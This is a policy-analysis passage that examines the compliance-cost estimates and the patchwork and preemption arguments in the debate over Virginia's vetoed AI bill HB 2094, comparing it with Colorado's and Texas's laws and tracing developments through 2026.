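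These answers are hard to evaluate. Rinehart took the idea from researchers who used interviews to simulate 1,052 real people and then measured how well the simulations matched them. His own test had no interviews with compliance officers and no record of actual hours to check the answers against. He admits that the estimates are "heroic" and offers them as a gut check. AEI's *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill*, a later article on another California bill, reports estimates from four models of $2 million to $6 million per firm over a decade. Their estimates for the whole economy range from billions of dollars to low trillions, which is too wide to be of much use to legislators.

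Rinehart is right that official estimates are unreliable too. He cites a study in which the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reviewed 200 federal paperwork estimates and found one too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours. Because the errors ran in both directions, they are a reason to doubt California's estimate of 120 hours but not to assume the true number is higher.

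Rinehart describes the California figures as a lower bound for AI regulation elsewhere because Colorado's law has similar provisions, but that claim is too strong for Virginia. California makes companies offer an opt-out, send the state a shortened version of each assessment every year and stop processing data if the risks outweigh the benefits. HB 2094 required none of this, though it did require some things that the two California rules, as he describes them, do not, such as a risk management programme and an appeal. The work per company might have been broadly similar, in which case our online lender would have spent up to about $40,000 in the first year and $6,000 to $12,000 a year after that. The economy-wide totals don't apply to Virginia because they depend on how many companies California's privacy law covers, and nobody in this debate counted the Virginia companies that used high-risk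 AI.

### Figures for HB 2094 itself

The best-documented cost figure for Virginia's bill covers only enforcement and leaves out everything that companies would have spent. In the Virginia Department of Planning and Budget's *State Fiscal Impact Statement* (2025), the attorney general's office puts the cost of its three extra staff at $425,475 a year from the 2027 fiscal year. The state might have needed many more staff as AI spread, as Thierer expected.

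The Virginia Institute for Public Policy estimated that compliance could cost small businesses between $10,000 and $500,000 a year and large corporations more than $10 million. The lender's $40,000 falls inside the small-business range, but the range is so wide that almost any estimate would. The institute's press release doesn't explain how it calculated these figures, which may include the cost of audits that legislators later dropped from the bill.

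The most widely quoted estimate of compliance costs came from the trade association Chamber of Progress, and sources report it differently. The R Street Institute wrote after the veto that the association had estimated costs for AI developers at nearly $30 million. National Law Review's *Virginia's Governor Vetos AI Bill* (2025) repeats that figure without a source. But the association's founder, Adam Kovacevich, had put the cost to Virginia's "AI stakeholders" at $290 million in an opinion article for Cardinal News. CIO Dive also gives $290 million, citing the association's February 2025 analysis.

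None of these accounts explains the method, but the arithmetic strongly suggests one. Kovacevich valued Virginia's AI sector at $1.71 billion. Seventeen per cent of that is $290.7 million, and a tenth of $290.7 million is $29 million. The association may well have applied the CEPS percentage to the whole sector to get the larger figure, and to only the 10% of systems that CEPS assumed to be high-risk to get the smaller one. If so, the $290 million repeats the mistake that CEPS corrected in 2021. The $29 million is closer to what CEPS meant, but it still assumes that Virginia's bill would have required as much work as the AI Act. Both figures would also leave out lenders, landlords and employers outside the AI sector, who would have had most of the duties.

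R Street said the cost would have "devastated" the state's small technology start-ups. That cost, estimated at $30 million, is less than 2% of the sector's estimated value. Some start-ups might have paid far more than their share, but the estimate does not show that.

### The Colorado projection

The largest estimates in the debate came after the veto and concern Colorado's original law. In *Unintended Costs*, a report for the free-enterprise Common Sense Institute, Young, McKennie and Hereford (2025) projected that the law would leave the state with about 40,000 fewer jobs and nearly $7 billion less economic output in 2030. Crenshaw, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, later quoted both figures alongside the Chamber's own analysis of the nationwide cost of such rules.

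Young and colleagues assumed, rather than found, that the law would raise production costs by 1% in finance, housing, health care, education, insurance and legal services. They entered that increase into a standard model of the regional economy. They call the assumption highly conservative and say they chose it partly because so little data existed. But for a hospital, 1% of production costs is 1% of all its spending, including nurses, drugs and buildings, not just its spending on AI. The model therefore estimates the effects of making six large sectors 1% more expensive, whatever the reason. The James Madison Institute had used a similar technique in Florida, where it estimated that an assumed 1% loss of productivity would cost the state's economy $38 billion.

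The same report contains a much smaller estimate based on actual spending. Young and colleagues assumed that the law would raise companies' spending on human-resources technology by 10%, and calculated a direct cost of about $99 million and 1,480 fewer jobs in 2030. This estimate covers only hiring and other staff decisions, so it can't replace the overall estimate of 40,000, but it shows how much that figure depends on the choice of 1%.

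Their estimate for developers grows in a similar way. A study of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) had found a 17% fall in venture capital deals, and they calculated that a similar fall in Colorado would eliminate 328 jobs. The same study found that the money raised per deal fell by nearly 40%, and using that figure raised the estimate to 764 jobs. They then assumed that the whole technology sector's contribution to growth would shrink by 40%, not just its venture funding, which raised the estimate to 30,359.

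The projection would fit Virginia badly in any case, because finance, health care and insurance account for about two-thirds of the 40,000 jobs, and HB 2094 exempted many companies in those sectors or treated them as already compliant. No one can now check the projection against events in Colorado, either. According to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026), the state replaced the law in May 2026, weeks before it was due to take effect.

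### Small firms

The critics had a stronger case when they argued that the bill would favour large companies. An impact assessment takes roughly as long to write whether a lender uses the model on 500 applicants or 5 million. At a first-year cost of $40,000, based on California's figures, the small lender would pay $80 per applicant and the large one less than a cent. Any mostly fixed cost gives the larger company an advantage, whatever the exact amount.

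The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected that HB 2094, unlike Virginia's data protection law, gave small businesses no explicit relief.

The bill had some provisions to reduce duplicate work. Ogletree Deakins notes that one impact assessment could cover several comparable systems. In *Victory in Virginia*, a post by the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, Jaisimha praised a clause that let companies reuse assessments written for an equivalent law in another jurisdiction. These provisions would have saved money, but mainly for companies with several systems or customers in several states, not for a lender with one model and one office in Roanoke.

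Any company that followed recognised standards would have been presumed to comply, but small firms would have found the standards harder to follow. CSIS asks readers to imagine a public school trying to implement ISO/IEC 42001, a highly technical document of about fifty pages. A public school is a poor example because the bill did not apply to government bodies, but a small private college would have had the same trouble. Such a college would probably have got more help from the documents that the developer had to give its customers.

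A complete exemption for small firms would have left some people without the bill's protections, and an applicant wrongly rejected by a small landlord's software is no better off than one rejected by a large landlord's. Colorado's original exemption was a compromise that left small businesses with some duties to consumers. CSIS suggests simpler assessments for deployers. Either change would have answered much of the small-firm objection and left most of the bill intact.

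### Whether regulation explains Europe's weak technology sector

Thierer told the subcommittee that 19 of the world's 25 largest digital companies are American and only two are European. He said that laws such as the GDPR and the AI Act had "decimated" European technology. The R Street Institute repeated the argument in its letter to Youngkin.

The gap is real, but the timing does not fit this explanation. Google, Amazon and Facebook were already among the most valuable companies in the world when the GDPR took effect in 2018. The AI Act became law only in 2024, and its rules for high-risk systems did not yet apply when Thierer testified. Europe also differs from the US in other ways that affect young companies, including less venture capital and a market divided by language and national law, so a count of large companies cannot show how much of the gap is due to regulation.

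There is better evidence for Thierer's view that compliance costs can discourage new companies, though he does not cite it in his testimony. The venture capital study that Young and colleagues drew on, by the economists Jia, Jin and Wagman, compared European deals with American ones before and after the GDPR. By Young and colleagues' account, Europe had 17–26% fewer deals a month and raised roughly 34–40% less per deal. The comparison with the US helps rule out worldwide changes in investment as the cause. Young and colleagues also cite a study that found the number of new mobile apps halved shortly after the GDPR took effect. The European Commission has itself proposed changes to the AI Act to make compliance easier.

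HB 2094 was much narrower than the GDPR, which applies to almost any organisation that handles Europeans' personal data. Virginia's bill covered nine kinds of decision, with extensive exemptions and small fines. Virginia start-ups that sell hiring or lending software could plausibly have felt a milder version of the same effect, but the European studies offer no evidence that the state would have become the "ghost town" that Kovacevich warned of.

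Kovacevich and Thierer also suggested that AI companies would move to friendlier states. But the bill protected consumers who lived in Virginia, wherever the company making the decision had its offices. If our lender had moved from Richmond to Raleigh, it would still have owed its Virginia applicants the same notices and appeals. To avoid these duties, it would have had to stop lending to Virginians or go back to having loan officers make the decisions. Young and colleagues say companies might stop selling some products in Colorado. For Virginia, that was a more realistic risk than technology firms leaving, but none of the cost estimates tried to measure it.

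## The patchwork argument and how the critics read the veto

The cost estimates cover one law at a time. The critics' patchwork argument is about the burden on a national company when many states pass such laws, each with its own definitions.

Writing in Hyperdimensional in February 2025, Ball listed ten states that were considering bills much like Colorado's: California, Connecticut, Illinois, Iowa, Maryland, Nebraska, New Mexico, Oklahoma, Texas and Virginia. The R Street Institute put the number at about a dozen and also named Massachusetts and New York. It counted more than 900 AI-related proposals in less than three months of 2025, or roughly 12 a day.

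The dozen Colorado-style bills are the relevant number for HB 2094. The 900 figure is a poor guide to what a lender would face because it includes federal proposals and bills on every AI subject, and most bills fail. Ball (2025), in *The Coming Year of AI Regulation in the States*, wrote that only a small fraction of the hundreds of state proposals in 2024 passed and that most of these were "fairly anodyne", such as measures on deepfakes or study committees.

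### Whether copied bills make a patchwork

The critics also said that these bills had a common source. The R Street Institute called them "copycat bills" from the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group, a coalition of state lawmakers. But if legislators copy their bills, the laws should be similar, and a company that already complies with one should find the next one cheaper to comply with. Ball acknowledged that a common framework is supposed to prevent a patchwork, but argued that the bills differed enough to create one anyway.

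The bill that the Virginia General Assembly passed closely resembles the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024). Seven of the eight subjects on Colorado's list of consequential decisions are also on Virginia's. Virginia's impact assessment had to contain everything that Colorado's did, plus an analysis of validity and reliability. Virginia's bill also exempted the same 18 kinds of technology as Colorado's and added autonomous vehicles.

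Small differences in wording could still change a company's duties. Colorado exempted listed technologies unless they were a substantial factor in a consequential decision, a condition Virginia's bill did not include. A lender that scored applicants with an AI tool inside a spreadsheet might therefore have owed them duties in Colorado but not in Virginia.

Suppose our online lender has customers in both states and wants a single procedure:

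| | Colorado's 2024 law | HB 2094 | What would satisfy both |
|---|---|---|---|
| When an AI output counts | It assists in the decision and could alter the outcome | It is the principal basis for the decision and could alter the outcome | Treat every scored application as covered |
| Loan decisions covered | Approval, refusal, cost and terms | Approval and refusal | Include interest rates |
| Timing of impact assessments | Every year, and within 90 days of a substantial modification | Before first use and before relying on a significant update | Assess before each use or update, and every year |
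| Reasons for a refusal | Always | Only if the refusal rests on data the applicant did not supply | Always give reasons |
| Notice to the applicant | Plain-language description of the system | The same, plus the characteristics it measures, how and why | Use Virginia's notice |

On each of these points, the lender could have obeyed both laws by following the stricter one, which is usually Colorado's. Both texts also allowed an impact assessment written for another law if it was "reasonably similar in scope and effect", so the lender could have written one assessment for both states, though it would still have had to check its notices and appeals against each law. Complying with Virginia's law would have cost much less for a lender that already complied with Colorado's than for one starting from scratch.

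This weakens the patchwork argument against HB 2094 in particular. The argument gets stronger as more states pass laws, because companies have to read every law and follow every amendment. Following the strictest rule everywhere also has a drawback, because it lets one state's legislature set policy for the others. R Street's *AI Policy Contagion*, an article from early 2026, says that California and New York will have much more influence over national AI policy than other states. That complaint is reasonable, but it is about the wrong legislature making uniform rules, not about a lack of uniformity.

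Some differences also arose because Virginia's legislators made the bill more lenient, for example by dropping the cost and terms of a loan from it. Any state that softens a shared template departs from it, so the critics could not easily have had bills that were both lighter and more alike.

### The working group and the Future of Privacy Forum

Ball traced the bills to the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a non-profit funded by most of the large technology companies, which had convened the working group. FPF's *Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group* describes the group as a bipartisan assembly of over 200 lawmakers from more than 45 states. Ball pointed out that nearly every legislator on its steering committee had introduced a bill on algorithmic discrimination, often in identical language. FPF staff had written broadly supportive opinion articles, and legislators had publicly thanked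 them for their efforts.

In a statement updated on 25 February 2025, the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) denied coordinating the bills. It said that lawmakers drove the agenda, that it had served as a "neutral facilitator" and that it had played no part in the Texas bill. It also said it no longer coordinated the group.

IAPP's *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation*, an open letter from lawmakers in the group, said they were working together on bills for 2025 and planned to release draft models by early January. It added that no member was bound to endorse another's model. The letter is good evidence that legislators shared drafts, but it doesn't show that FPF wrote them. Ball conceded that it was impossible to say who had led the work, though he found it hard to believe that FPF had been entirely neutral.

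It is unclear why the answer should count against the bills. Legislators often borrow model legislation, and R Street's 2026 article recommends borrowing it from the American Legislative Exchange Council, whose advocacy arm opposed HB 2094.

### Youngkin's reasons

Governor Youngkin's *Governor's Veto* (2025) makes three of the critics' arguments: that existing laws on discrimination, privacy, data use and libel already protected consumers, that the bill would especially burden small firms without large legal departments, and that it would cost Virginia jobs and investment. Youngkin also thought the bill's framework too rigid for a fast-moving industry. He did not mention vague definitions, the patchwork or the European Union, and he did not estimate compliance costs.

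The overlap does not show that the think tanks persuaded Youngkin. Business groups had made the same arguments, and he had his own reasons to worry about growth, since he takes credit in the statement for helping to launch 10,000 start-ups. Andrews notes in *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill* that Youngkin could have sent the bill back with amendments. An exemption for small firms would have been easy to draft, so his outright veto suggests that he objected to the whole framework.

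Youngkin also cited Executive Order 30, which he issued in 2024, as evidence that he supported responsible AI governance. But HB 2094 applied only to private parties, and the order set rules for AI in the state's executive branch, so it did nothing for people applying to our lender.

Youngkin was not against all AI legislation. The Transparency Coalition's *Virginia Gov. Youngkin signs one AI bill, vetoes another* (2025) reports that on the day he vetoed HB 2094, he signed HB 2124, another of Maldonado's bills, which extended defamation law to AI-generated content. That fits Thierer's advice to amend existing laws.

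### Rival readings of the veto

Thierer's commentary for the R Street Institute linked the veto to a change in a Texas bill. Ten days before the veto, Representative Giovanni Capriglione had introduced HB 149, a rewrite of his Texas Responsible AI Governance Act. The original was very similar to Virginia's bill, and the new version dropped what Thierer considered its most heavy-handed parts. He thought the two events could be an important turning point in AI policy. He also told other states that the lesson was not to import the European model, although Youngkin had said nothing about Europe.

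The Pelican Institute's *State Legislation on AI* called the veto courageous and expressed hope that other governors would treat it as a precedent. It also objected that the bill was inconsistent, citing an example from the Center for Data Innovation. An insurer using AI to decide who gets a home loan would probably have been exempt, while a housing association using AI to screen tenants would not have been. The inconsistency is real, but a legislature could fix it either by covering the insurer or by exempting the housing association.

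EPIC would have preferred to cover both. In EPIC's *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025), its law fellow Kara Williams said the group was "pleased to see it vetoed" because of the bill's loopholes and exemptions, and urged other states not to repeat Virginia's mistakes. Thierer also welcomed the veto but hoped for the opposite result, while Maldonado was disappointed by it.

### Colorado and Texas after the veto

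Colorado officials already had doubts about their state's AI law before Virginia's veto. Governor Polis criticised its "complex compliance regime" when he signed it, and a task force then spent months looking for improvements. According to Ball, the task force's report of 30 January 2025 found consensus only on a few minor changes. Task force members still disagreed about the definition of "substantial factor" and the duty of care. The R Street Institute blamed groups that wanted stricter rules, saying they had opposed every attempt to soften the law.

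Legislators then postponed the law from February to 30 June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department challenged it in court. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April. The state replaced the law before any court decided whether it was valid.

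SB 26-189 repealed the 2024 provisions and enacted new ones (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). Senators introduced the bill on 1 May and passed it 34 to 1, the House passed it 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on 14 May. The 2024 law will therefore never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

The new law starts on 1 January 2027. Developers must still give deployers documentation on a system's intended uses, training data and limitations. Deployers must tell people when they are dealing with a covered system. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the system played. That person can ask to see and correct the data and can request meaningful human review. The attorney general enforces the law and, until 2030, must give companies 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed. The legislature's summary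 no longer lists a duty of care, a risk management programme or an annual impact assessment.

Colorado's law covers technology that "materially influences" a decision about employment. If an employer uses ChatGPT to reject 380 of 400 applicants, it very probably does so, and the 380 should get a notice, an explanation and the chance to ask for human review. Colorado's law, though lighter, is therefore better for these applicants than the bill Youngkin vetoed, HB 2094, which would have given them at most the notice.

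The new law also voids contract clauses that would indemnify a company for its own discriminatory use of software (Holland & Knight, 2026). EPIC still objected, saying the law removed many safety and testing requirements.

Texas enacted its rewritten bill, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to WashU Law's *Comprehensive Schemes*. The law forbids companies from developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and disparate impact alone is not enough to prove that intent.

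Thierer was therefore largely right about these three states. None of them now has a law requiring the risk programmes and impact assessments that he opposed. But the veto is not an obvious cause, since Texas had rewritten its bill before the veto, and Colorado had its own doubts and faced a lawsuit and federal pressure. Moving away from those requirements has also made the states less alike. All three once considered versions of the same bill, but Texas now has a law about intent, Colorado has one about notices and appeals, and Virginia has neither.

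R Street had become more pessimistic by early 2026. *AI Policy Contagion*, written with the American Consumer Institute, another market-oriented group, counts more than 1,500 AI-related bills and warns that bad ideas are spreading from state to state. Algorithmic discrimination bills come first on its list of the ten worst ideas, and it says they "continue to spread". Its examples only weakly support that claim. It names Texas and South Carolina as conservative states where people have pushed Colorado's model, but R Street had praised Texas a year earlier for abandoning that model. The article appeared before Colorado replaced its law, though it says legislators there were already trying to scale the law back.

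The article makes a better case for the patchwork argument on other subjects. It describes separate patchworks for chatbots and for algorithmic pricing, and says state legislators floated more than 50 proposals on pricing in 2025. Chatbot laws differ in their definitions, aims and compliance rules. Some cover all chatbots, while others cover only companion chatbots, use by children or mental health. A company selling one chatbot nationwide could find these laws harder to reconcile than two versions of Colorado's law.

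### Virginia under Governor Spanberger

Democrats won the governorship and gained seats in the House of Delegates in November 2025, which should have helped Maldonado revive HB 2094. But VPM News' *Most artificial intelligence legislation in Virginia was tabled until 2027* (2026) reports that legislators dropped or postponed most of 2026's AI bills. Delegate Cliff Hayes, the Democrat who chairs the House technology committee, required that an AI bill not conflict with the state's data protection law, cost the state much money or clash with President Trump's executive order on state AI laws.

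The order threatened to withhold federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. The threat applied only to "non-deployment" funds, the money left over after a state has paid to build its networks, so less than Virginia's full allocation of close to $1.5 billion was at risk. It still worried legislators. Hayes's committee postponed a bill requiring health insurers to disclose their use of AI in claims, and its sponsor, Senator Saddam Azlan Salim, blamed a federal government "who does not want us to do anything". Maldonado's bill to protect children from harmful chatbots was also delayed until 2027, even though the order allowed states to regulate child safety.

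Money was one reason, but Hayes also thought many of the bills were premature and technically unsound, and said it was not always best for a state to go first. Governor Abigail Spanberger's office said it was working with sponsors to protect workers while taking business and the broadband money into account.

Williams Mullen's *General Assembly “Hot Topic” Bills as of the End of the 2026* (2026) lists two sets of AI measures that Spanberger signed. One directed a legislative commission to study whether independent organisations could verify the safety of AI systems, and the other dealt with AI in schools. A bill that would have required AI developers to make certain disclosures failed. Neither Williams Mullen nor VPM News mentions a successor to HB 2094. EPIC had hoped to help write a stronger bill in 2026, but Virginia has so far passed neither such a bill nor a revised HB 2094.

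### Federal preemption

Trump signed the order, Executive Order 14365, on 11 December 2025. In it, he told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the laws that conflicted with federal policy. He also asked agencies to consider attaching conditions to discretionary grants and told officials to draft a proposal for Congress. R Street called the order an important step but said the administration could not solve the problem on its own.

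EPIC agrees that the administration cannot do so, but on legal grounds. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes EPIC's director, Alan Butler, as writing that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. EPIC told the commission that the agency had no power to preempt state law either.

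Congress has that power but has not used it. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill, but the final version left it out. In Privacy Daily's *Multistate AI Group Seeks GOP Buy-In Against 10-Year Moratorium* (2025), Maldonado said the moratorium looked like part of a concerted industry effort to stop state bills. Ball had predicted that preemption would get harder once states had Colorado-style laws, because those states' representatives in Congress would defend the laws. Congress has still not passed preemption, even though Colorado's original law never took effect and Virginia's bill failed, so there must be other obstacles.

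Preemption needs votes from both parties, as Jung (2026) argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, written for TechFreedom, a technology policy group. The proposed compromises would give the critics much less than they wanted. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, that would have preempted state laws for only three years. Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but would leave alone state rules for companies that use AI. If HB 2094 and the FRONTIER Act were both law, our lender would still owe its applicants every notice and appeal, though the firm that built the model might escape some of its documentation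 duties.

A Senate draft would go further, but Thierer might object to parts of it. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the draft would override state AI laws, but it would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. That blocking power is much closer to the permitting process Thierer warned Virginia about than anything in HB 2094.

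By late November 2026 Congress had passed none of these bills, and Democrats were due to take control of the House in January. Trahan now wants federal law to set a minimum standard and let states keep or write rules that protect people more. A national company could then still face stricter rules in some states.
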